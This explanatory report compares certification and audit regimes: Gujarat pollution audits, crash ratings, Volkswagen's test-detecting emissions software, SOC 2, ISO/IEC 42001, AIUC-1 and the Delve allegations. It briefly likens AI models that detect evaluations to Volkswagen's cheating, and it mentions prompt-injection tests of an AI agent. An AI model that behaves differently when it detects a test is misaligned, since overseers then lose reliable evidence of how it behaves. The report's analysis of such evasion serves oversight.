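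### What factory auditors report

Western brands that buy from overseas factories often rely on private auditors to check working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined what affects the number of violations these auditors report, using data from nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had less training or experience, was all male, or had visited that supplier before.

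The result on repeat visits concerns individual auditors (Toffel 2015), so an audit firm could act on it by sending different people and still keep the client. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also reports that auditors with training in auditing found more violations, while those with higher educational credentials did not.

These results agree with the Gujarat experiment on payment, but they are weaker evidence because nobody randomly assigned who paid or which auditors returned to the same factory. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might be better run, and a factory might have fixed its faults since the auditor's last visit. Statistical adjustments can reduce such problems, but someone else has to inspect the same factory soon afterwards to find out whether the auditor missed something.

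Gujarat also shows the risk of relying on rotation alone. Its old system already made plants change auditors after three years, and the readings were still false. A plant could look for another lenient auditor when it had to switch. Rotation may well stop auditors from growing too friendly with a client, but the client shouldn't choose the replacement.

### A number, a limit and an instrument

The Gujarat researchers could measure false reporting because auditors had to record a number, the law set a limit for it, and anyone with the right instrument could repeat the measurement. If the auditors had reported only "pass" or "fail", the regulator would have seen what looked like a mostly compliant industry, without the suspicious cluster of readings just under the limit of 150.

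Factory audits are harder to repeat. If an auditor reports that the fire exits are clear and a second auditor finds one blocked two weeks later, the first may have been careless or the factory may have blocked the exit after the first audit. Children's apps fall somewhere in between. Another team could repeat Reyes and colleagues' test on the same version of an app, but the law sets no numerical limit on what the app may send, and whether it may legally send an identifier can depend on how the recipient uses it.

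## Car crash ratings and diesel emissions certificates

Another team can check the numbers from car tests, as it could with the pollution readings in Gujarat. American buyers have had crash ratings since the late 1970s, and there is fairly good evidence that drivers of highly rated cars are less likely to die in a crash. But the US government also certified as clean nearly 600,000 Volkswagen group diesels that, on the road, emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant. Carmakers could not choose a lenient certifier in either program, so something else must explain why only the crash ratings worked.

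### Who chooses the car

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set up its crash rating program in 1978. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) lists two aims, informing buyers and getting carmakers to exceed the legal minimum. In the frontal test, the full width of the front of a car carrying dummies hits a rigid barrier at 35 mph, and NHTSA publishes a rating of one to five stars. The agency buys the cars from dealers, choosing models that it expects to sell well or that have a new structure. The vehicles NHTSA listed for model year 2024 made up about 86% of the new fleet.

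The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has run its own crash tests since 1995. Car insurers fund it entirely, and they pay out less when fewer people get hurt. In its first test, now called the moderate overlap test, the car hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its width, on the driver's side. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that this test is harder on the car's structure than a full-width crash, which is harder on belts and airbags. Engineers measure how far the structure intrudes into the cabin and the forces on the dummy's sensors. They also put greasepaint on the dummy's head to see what it hits. The car then gets one of four public grades: good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

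These ratings avoid the adverse selection that undermined TRUSTe's seal. The tester chooses which cars to crash, so the maker of a weak car can't opt out by not applying. The tester publishes poor grades as well as good ones.

Crash testers aren't completely separate from carmakers. IIHS also buys its cars from dealers, but a maker that wants a test outside the regular schedule reimburses it for the car. IIHS can't crash every model, so it bases some ratings on makers' own tests. Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), makers must submit video and sensor data, and a company with no record at IIHS can hardly use this route. IIHS destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating, so an outsider who wanted to check a result would have to buy the car and repeat the test. In Europe, makers can sponsor tests of their own cars, although Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*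 says the process is the same whoever sponsors the test.

### Deaths in cars with good and poor ratings

A crash rating is useful only if the results from laboratory dummies predict what happens to people in real crashes. Comparing deaths per registered car is a poor way to check this, because death rates depend on the driver as well as the car. If cautious parents buy one model and young men who speed buy another, the first can have fewer deaths even if it protects people no better in a crash.

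Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, avoided much of this problem by studying crashes between two vehicles. Because both drivers are in the same collision, a driver's tendency to get into crashes matters much less. The study used 12 years of federal records of fatal crashes. According to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004), the researchers also controlled for vehicle weight and the drivers' age and sex.

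In head-on crashes between similar vehicles, the odds of death were about 74% lower for drivers of cars rated good in a frontal test than for drivers of cars rated poor. The margin of error runs from 28% to 91%, so the protection could be modest or very large. Across all crashes between two similar vehicles, the estimated reduction was only 34% and could have been due to chance. A smaller effect makes sense here because a frontal test doesn't measure much about how a car performs when hit from the side. Deaths per registered vehicle were generally lower for cars rated good than for those rated poor, but cars with middle ratings didn't always fall in between.

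Later IIHS research found smaller benefits in frontal crashes. IIHS now estimates the benefit in head-on crashes at 46%, based on 14 years of data. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) examines a newer test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Teoh and Monfort divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported crashes, and controlled for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved.

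| IIHS test | Crashes compared | Drop in driver's risk of death, good rating against poor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap (Farmer) | Head-on, similar vehicles | 74% (measured in odds) |
| Moderate overlap (IIHS, 14 years of data) | Head-on, similar vehicles | 46% |
| Small overlap (Teoh and Monfort) | All frontal crashes | 12% |
| Original side test (IIHS, a decade of data) | Left-side crashes | 70% |

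The figure is only 12% partly because most cars already had a good rating in the older frontal test when IIHS introduced the small overlap test, and many of the crashes counted were not small overlap crashes. A buyer choosing between two cars today can probably expect a benefit closer to 12% than to 74%.

All four results come from the organization that awards the ratings. NHTSA (1994) also checked its own program and found that belted drivers died more often in head-on collisions if their cars had scored badly, after adjusting for weight, age and sex. Two economists, Harless and Hoffer (2007), did the best outside check. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, they compared cars from the same model line before and after a change in rating. People who buy one version of a model are probably much like those who buy the next, so this comparison removes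 most of the difference between drivers. Passenger cars with one to four stars had significantly higher death rates than those with five.

They found the same for IIHS's frontal test in passenger cars, but not in trucks. They urged caution about the IIHS results because their sample, which covered model years 1987 to 2001, included few vehicle lines that IIHS had tested twice, according to VCU News (2007). A redesigned car may also differ from the old one in ways a frontal test doesn't measure, such as having better brakes, and the method would attribute the effects of those differences to the rating.

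Buyers can easily miss two limits of crash ratings. A small car with a good frontal rating usually protects its driver less well than a heavier car with the same rating, because the heavier car hits the barrier with more energy and so passes a harder test. The ratings also measure only how well a car protects the people inside it, not what it does to the car it hits.

### Better design or a different mix of cars

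The evidence so far shows that good ratings identify safer cars. It is harder to tell whether the ratings made cars safer, because roads, drivers and laws were changing at the same time.

Farmer and Lund (2015), in *The effects of vehicle redesign on the risk of driver death*, separated the effect of vehicle design from other influences on driver deaths by following models that stayed the same from one year to the next. If the death rate in an unchanged model rises or falls, the cause must be the car's age, its driver or the road. From these changes, they estimated that 7,700 fewer drivers died in 2012 than would have died if the 1985 fleet had never changed. Without new designs, the risk would have stopped falling in 1993 and climbed until 2006.

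Drivers and roads therefore don't account for those 7,700 lives, but shifts between vehicle types might account for some, because Farmer and Lund count them as part of vehicle change. Their separate figures for each type mostly avoid this problem. Driver death risk fell by 51% in cars, 61% in pickups and 79% in SUVs between each type's worst model year and 2009. Starting from the worst year exaggerates the decline, but 2009 models as a whole still had about half the risk of 1984 models.

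It is unclear how much of this is due to crash ratings. Legal standards became stricter over the same years, and IIHS itself attributes much of the fall in rollover deaths to electronic stability control, which helps prevent crashes. For side crashes, we can estimate a rough upper bound on the effect of ratings. In 2003 about one in five vehicles earned a good side rating, and nearly all the others were rated poor. Nearly all current designs are rated good. If a good rating cuts the risk by 70%, that change would have reduced driver deaths in left-side crashes by about 65%. Not all of that reduction would be due to the test, because some makers would surely have fitted side airbags or stronger pillars without it.

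*Frontal NCAP performance and field injury over 40 years* (2024) disputes that the government's frontal test still does any good. In the crash records it examined, about 1.66% of belted drivers in frontal crashes were seriously or fatally injured in vehicles from before 1990, and 1.39% in vehicles from 2010 or later, a difference that could be due to chance. It argues that carmakers have been "tuning" belts and airbags for one severe crash, although about two-thirds of severe injuries to belted occupants in frontal crashes happen in milder crashes.

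The point about milder crashes is good, but the finding of no progress is weaker. The margins of error are so wide that the risk could have halved without the study detecting it. In the study's figures, the risk of severe injury in crashes about as violent as the government's test fell from 14.1% to 7.3% between two sets of crash records.

The complaint that the test had stopped driving improvement dates back to at least 2005. That year *Vehicle Safety*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, judged the program a success but found that scores had risen until the ratings barely differed. At that point carmakers have little to gain from doing better. NHTSA toughened its criteria for 2011 models. IIHS replaces or drops tests once nearly every car passes (IIHS, 2025). Its current side test involves 82% more energy than the original.

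### The passenger's side

IIHS added the driver-side small overlap test in 2012 because drivers were still dying when the front corner of a car hit a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such a crash misses most of the structure that carmakers had built to absorb the impact. Most models did badly at first. By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating.

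IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good passenger-side rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's cabin caved in by up to 13 inches more than in the driver-side test, and its door opened. Two other models looked the same on both sides but also caved in further on the passenger side, and IIHS suspected that their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver side.

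Seven vehicles of one type are a small sample, and part of the gap between driver and passenger protection had legitimate reasons. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side. IIHS had also encouraged automakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly, since every car has a driver. Still, more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

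This episode is the best evidence that the test changed cars, though it is usually told as a warning about designing to the test. If makers had been strengthening their cars because of new laws or general progress in engineering, they would have had little reason to strengthen only the driver's side. Another IIHS comparison supports this. Two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, did well when IIHS ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger side. Makers sell many of these models in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side, so they had a reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

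IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its top award. In the first group tested, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned good ratings, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). These cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so the comparison is loose. But in 2018, five of seven newly tested small SUVs also earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Most vehicles earn them today. IIHS then turned to the back seat, where protection had lagged behind the front, and in 2022 it put a second dummy behind the driver.

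### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

A maker can't sell a new car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The maker applies for each model year with the results of emissions tests that follow a published federal procedure. A technician drives the car through a fixed pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still.

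In 2006, Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for the American market realized that they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would want. They wrote software to detect emissions tests instead. Volkswagen admitted this in the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

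Volkswagen's software checked whether the car's readings matched the published emissions test. According to the EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, it used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car whose wheels turn at changing speeds while nobody steers is probably on rollers. When the readings matched the test, the car ran its full emissions controls, and otherwise it cut them back.

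Cheating made the cars easier to sell. Larger models cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more trunk space and longer intervals between services.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some Volkswagen cars, and engineers suspected that the test-detection software was leaving the cars in test mode during ordinary driving, which strained the exhaust system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says that Volkswagen changed the software in 2014 so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. The new software also used the angle of the steering wheel to help detect tests. Volkswagen installed it in cars already on the road and told customers and regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

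West Virginia University researchers exposed the gap by measuring three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired them for only about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes in California with varied driving conditions, and one trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The often-quoted figure of 40 times, from EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, is a maximum.

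The results came out in March 2014, more than five years after the first of these cars went on sale. Volkswagen then spent about 18 months blaming technical faults while California's air regulator ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion.

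### Why repeating the test would not have helped

In Gujarat, a second team caught false readings by measuring the same chimney in the same way. That method would not have worked with Volkswagen, because the car's software would have detected an honest second laboratory's test too and produced the same clean result. Independence, random assignment and better pay for the tester would have made no difference, because the fault lay in the car's behaviour. Only a measurement under conditions the software didn't identify as a test could reveal the gap between test and road emissions. AI models that can detect an evaluation pose the same problem.

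Volkswagen was an extreme case of a more common problem. In 2017 ICCT reported that diesel cars in 11 major markets had passed laboratory tests but emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road. A later ICCT analysis of European diesels built before road testing began there in 2017 found "suspicious" emissions in at least 77% of results. ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading doesn't prove that a maker cheated, because a car can pass a gentle test without cheating and still pollute more on a steep hill.

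Regulators responded by making tests harder to predict. Within days of its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add checks to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Volkswagen's settlement requires it to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment used to detect its violations.

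Crash tests are as predictable as the emissions test, since makers know the speed, the barrier and the dummy years ahead. But a car can't have a stronger pillar only during the test. Whatever a maker builds in to pass also protects the driver in a similar crash on the road, so a fixed crash test can leave gaps, like the passenger's side, without making the result false. A published test also shows makers exactly what to improve, which a secret one would not. The emissions result could be false because software could turn the clean behaviour on and off, and Volkswagen gained by turning it off.

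Crash ratings are moving closer to that situation because IIHS now rates automatic emergency braking, which depends on software, and accepts established makers' own test data if their earlier results were good. In principle, the software could end up braking better for the standard test target than for a real pedestrian. A milder version of the problem has already appeared without cheating. IIHS first tested pedestrian braking only in daylight. It then found that most systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen, and added a night test in 2022.

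## Management-system certificates, from factory safety to ISO/IEC 42001

Most of the certificates that AI companies buy today are based on an audit of the company, whereas crash tests and emissions tests examine a product. The auditor checks whether the company has a management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks, and whether its staff follow it. Manufacturers have bought certificates of this kind for decades, so there is reasonable evidence on whether they make workplaces safer.

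### How an auditor checks a management system

A laboratory certifying a power saw might measure how fast the blade stops. An auditor certifying the factory's management system would instead ask who is responsible for blade safety, whether the factory records accidents, and whether managers act on them. A factory could pass that audit and still make a dangerous saw. But its certificate stays relevant when it brings out a new model, while a laboratory test of the old model does not.

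The certifier usually audits in two stages. It first reads the firm's policies and manuals, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether practice matches the documents. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full audit before renewal. The number of audit days depends mainly on the firm's headcount, adjusted for risk and complexity. A surveillance audit takes roughly a third as long as the first audit, so a firm that got six auditor-days at the start would get about two in each of the next two years, which is only enough time to check a sample of the records.

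Certifiers in turn need accreditation for each standard they certify against. The accounting firm Aprio, for example, obtained it for the international AI management standard in 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and files, and watches some of its audits. The certifier pays for this review, which mostly checks its procedures for auditing other companies' procedures.

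### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Viswanathan and colleagues combined client records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to an earlier version of their study, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*

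They found both a selection effect and a treatment effect. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified in the first place. After certification, injuries and illnesses fell by 20% compared with a matched group of uncertified workplaces of similar size and industry, according to BSI. Bureau Veritas and BSI both sell these certificates, so they have reason to publicize a favorable study, but the injury records came from the government.

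Those records still depend on what employers report, and a manager who wants to impress the certifier could leave out minor injuries. BSI adds that the decline held for injuries of every severity, which makes underreporting a less likely explanation because severe injuries such as amputations are much harder to hide. A more serious problem is that matching on size and industry can't rule out that firms sought certification during an overhaul already under way. The firms studied were also clients of large certifiers, which may be more careful than small ones.

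In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion from 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. Safety improved more than expected after certification, and the gains were larger at firms with more complex operations and closely interdependent processes. This is plausible because a written procedure helps most when a mistake in one department can hurt someone in another.

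Certificates for something other than safety seem to improve safety less. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster. But Levine and Toffel found only a slight decline in injury rates and no decline in the total cost of injuries. A few severe injuries usually account for much of that cost, so ISO 9001 may have prevented some minor accidents but not the most severe ones.

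*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* also finds a small association between ISO 9001 certificates and lower injury rates, across 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1% increase in a country's certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower injury rate, so a doubling would correspond to a rate about 3% lower. Countries that were getting richer probably gained certificates and safer jobs at the same time, so this is weak evidence that certification itself reduces injuries.

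The OHSAS result is the most encouraging evidence so far that certification itself can prevent harm, but it may depend on whether the certified company also suffers from that harm. When workers get hurt, an American employer loses their labour and usually pays more for insurance, so it has its own reasons to fix a hazard that an audit reveals. An AI developer may never learn that its product gave a stranger bad medical advice.

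### The certified factory in Karachi

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Many of them died behind locked exit doors. Three weeks earlier, on August 20, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*.

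Social Accountability International, a New York non-profit that got much of its funding from corporations, was responsible for the standard. Its sister body SAAS accredited the certifiers. One certifier, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate and used a subcontractor for the audit.

Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors visited the factory in August and that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. Fire protection was therefore part of one of the nine areas. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reports that an SA8000 certificate followed an audit of "policies, procedures and documentation". Such an audit can establish that a factory has an evacuation plan, but someone has to try the doors during a shift to find out whether workers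 can get out.

RINA defended its work in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It said that the factory met the standard when it was audited about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed conditions very different from those the auditors had seen. This could be true of the doors, which can be locked quickly, but it is harder to believe of the other conditions that critics describe. Karamat Ali, a Pakistani labour advocate, told Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* that the factory stored chemicals in the basement and had sealed its windows as well as its exits. If he is right, either the factory did all of this in the two months or so after the audit, or the auditors missed it.

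Earlier auditors had looked specifically at fire safety. KiK, the German discount retailer that was the factory's main customer, wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory repeatedly until "no fire safety findings were left". The last audit was in December 2011, nine months before the fire. KiK said it then placed its orders in good faith. If the audits led the factory to fix real hazards, that was a treatment effect, but it had either faded by September 2012 or existed mainly in the reports.

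A Karachi court decided in 2020 that the fire was arson. It sentenced two men to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison, while the owners received no sentence, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. A factory needs working exits whatever starts the fire, and the certificate was supposed to rule out faults like the locked doors, even though no safety audit could be expected to stop an arsonist.

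The supervision of RINA was also weak. After the fire, RINA reviewed its own audit together with SAAS, the body that had accredited it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018) reports that eight human rights, labour and consumer groups filed a complaint in 2018 with the Italian office that handles breaches of the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect the dangers.

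The Karachi factory is a single case, so it doesn't disprove an average decline of 20% across many American workplaces, and that decline doesn't make the Karachi certificate any better. The American firms also faced government inspectors and lawsuits, so their certificates were never their workers' only protection. The cross-country study complicates this explanation a little, because it found a stronger link between ISO 9001 and fewer injuries where laws protecting workers were weak.

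### What AI companies buy now

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The accounting firm Sensiba, which certifies companies under the standard, describes it as a framework for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, including risks to fairness, transparency, security and reliability. The auditor checks that the company has assessed these risks, assigned people to deal with them and kept records of its own tests, but doesn't run the model. A company could pass even if its chatbot gives dangerous answers, as long as the company has a working process for finding and handling such problems. The company pays the certifier, and usually publishes the certificate but not the audit report. A certificate may cover only one office or one product line, so its scope is worth checking.

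SOC 2 is older and has little to do with AI. Lazzarotti explains in *The Delve Scandal* that it is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Companies advertise SOC 2 as if it were a certificate, but it is an accountant's opinion and may list exceptions. Business customers can normally read the full report only on request. A clean report on an AI company is some evidence that strangers can't easily get at customers' data, but it isn't evidence about how the company's models will behave.

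AIUC-1 comes much closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Besides checking a company's safeguards, testers try to make the agent misbehave. According to CFO Dive, the accounting firm KPMG put its agent, aIQ Capture, through more than 900 tests. Some checked whether it made things up, and others used prompt injection, hiding instructions in the material an agent reads. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

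| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | Procedures for managing AI risks | Controls over security, availability, privacy and similar matters | An agent's safeguards and behaviour |
| By whom | Accredited certifier | Licensed accounting firm | Audit firm approved by AIUC |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| What the public sees | Usually the certificate | Usually only that a report exists | The certificate and any results the company announces |
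| Does the audit test AI behaviour? | No | No | Yes |

Passing 900 tests can't rule out rare failures. An agent that fails an average of once in every 300 tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing 900 tests drawn at random from its ordinary work. At 10,000 tasks a day, that agent would fail about 33 times daily. Tests designed to provoke an agent are harder than ordinary work, so each may reveal more, but an attacker can try far more than 900 attacks.

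KPMG's result is also a count of tests, not of incidents among the agent's users. To show that AIUC-1 prevents harm, someone would have to do for AI agents what Viswanathan and colleagues did for factories. The OHSAS findings can't substitute for such a study, because employers had a fairly settled definition of injury and had to record injuries, while AI companies have no equally settled definition of an incident.

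Companies that AIUC-1 serves help set its rules through the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 security leaders from large companies. Many of these companies buy AI agents, so they have reason to want strict tests. But KPMG, which announced that it would join the consortium, now holds an AIUC-1 certificate, so it will help write a standard under which it is certified.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Its stated subject is "business risk", according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). That suits a bank choosing a customer service agent, but some harm an agent can do to outsiders poses little risk to the business using it. The certification is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of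 Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

### When the certifier also sells insurance

AIUC describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, according to a press release from Fieldguide (2026), a company it has certified. Providing insurance could give AIUC a stronger incentive to audit carefully than an ordinary certifier has. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an insured loss of $2 million, an average cost of $40,000 a year. If a careful audit leads to repairs that halve the chance, the insurer saves an average of $20,000 a year on that client. An ordinary certifier would save nothing and might lose the client by insisting on the repairs.

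Car insurers, who fund IIHS's crash tests, have a similar incentive, but IIHS doesn't depend on carmakers' fees or wait for carmakers to apply. A company that expects its agent to fail AIUC's tests can choose not to apply.

The incentive also works only if the organization that sets the standard bears a good share of the losses. Firms that arrange insurance often pass most of the risk to other insurers and keep a commission. Those that do earn more by selling more policies, much as a certifier earns more by issuing more certificates. A policy that pays for a client's own losses also gives the insurer no reason to worry about people who are harmed by the agent but never sue.

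Car insurers also have decades of claims to learn from, whereas insurers of AI agents must set their first prices with very little data and might reward safeguards that do nothing. They could correct such mistakes over time using claims records. Those records would also be a good source for the missing comparison of certified and uncertified agents, if insurers were willing to share them.

### The allegations against Delve

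Many companies prepare for a SOC 2 audit with software that collects evidence and suggests policies. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells such software and says it has more than 1,700 customers. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking compliance. The author alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them without real checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

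In a proper SOC 2 audit, the client describes its systems, and the auditor designs the tests and writes the conclusions. DeepDelver's evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to 494 draft SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its business. A few spreadsheet rows held random letters, apparently typed to test the system, and these had also produced reports.

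Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it did not issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and wrote the final opinions. It said that clients using the same standard controls would naturally have similar text, and it described its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for clients to edit.

Templates are a good explanation for the sentence about scanning devices, but a much weaker one for the test results. All 259 Type II drafts reported that the client had no security incident, significant change in key staff roles or customer departure during the period, which was typically three months. If each client had a 95% chance of no significant staff changes in three months, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than two in a million.

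Delve can still answer that these were only drafts, which the auditors would correct after their own tests. DeepDelver replies that the final reports on clients' websites matched the drafts except for the auditor's signature, and gives two companies as examples. If the same is true of most clients, it is hard to see what the auditors' tests added. But DeepDelver is an anonymous critic with a grievance, and matching text alone can't prove that an auditor did no work.

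Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation involved in audits, and offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. Kaushik still rejected the fraud claims, which he attributed to fabrication and data taken out of context. He said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its audit tracking spreadsheet, thereby confirming that the spreadsheet was Delve's.

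The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients said they were moving to competitors. One was the AI coding company Lovable, which also holds an AIUC-1 certificate. These reactions show that Delve lost trust, but not which reports, if any, were false. Outsiders could better judge how reliable the first audits were if Delve published how many clients passed a repeat audit by a firm outside its old network.

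DeepDelver's account of being a customer is informative even without the fraud claims. Delve first asked for $15,000, then offered $6,000 with a second certificate and a security test included after the client mentioned a competitor. The client had no time to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them. It needed a report to show its own customers, and a more thorough audit would only have cost it more. The customers who relied on the report had no part in choosing the auditor.

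### Who checks the SOC 2 auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm, Schellman, sells both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 audits. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001, while AIUC approves the auditors for its own standard, AIUC-1. For SOC 2, an accounting firm in the AICPA's program must have another accountant review its work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025).

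The AICPA was worried about rushed SOC 2 audits before the Delve story broke, and it tightened peer reviews of such audits in May 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that checking a single audit file is often not enough. When a reviewer sees warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, the new guidance suggests comparing several SOC 2 files, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, the audits don't meet professional standards. The audit firm may then have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its completed audits.

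This check is easy and sensible, because identical SOC 2 reports are as suspicious as Gujarat's cluster of pollution readings just under the limit. But a peer reviewer works from the auditor's files, so an audit firm that skipped the tests and had software write a different report for each client could still pass, unless someone repeated the tests at the client.

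## Breast implants, European notified bodies and the EU AI Act

The European Union keeps some products off the market until an outside assessor has approved them, whereas an American company can sell software without a SOC 2 report or a privacy seal. In most cases, the maker chooses and pays the assessor. This system failed badly with breast implants, and the EU then reformed it for medical devices. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the same system.

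### How a product gets its CE mark

A maker puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU law. The law sets only broad "essential requirements", for instance that a medical device must not endanger patients. European standards organizations fill in the details, such as how to test the strength of an implant's shell. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, it counts as a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that products built to it meet the requirements it covers. A maker may use another method but must then show that the product meets those requirements. This presumption of conformity resembles a safe harbor, although authorities can still act against a product that turns out to be dangerous.

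Makers of low-risk devices, such as ordinary wheelchairs, assess their own products. Makers of riskier devices need a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products before they go on sale. The name comes from the state's duty to notify the European Commission of each designation. A maker can use a notified body in any member state, so a strict national authority can't stop local companies from choosing a more lenient assessor abroad.

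The EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003. Makers could then choose to have a notified body audit their quality system and examine the implant's design file. Like the management-system certifiers, the notified body mostly checked procedures and documents.

### Eight announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which first approved its quality system in October 1997. In February 2004 PIP submitted its silicone implant for the stricter assessment required by the implant's new risk class. The design file listed a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. TÜV issued the certificate 19 days later. By then, PIP had been secretly filling implants with its own unapproved gel for more than a year.

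TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). TÜV never ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they learned an audit was coming.

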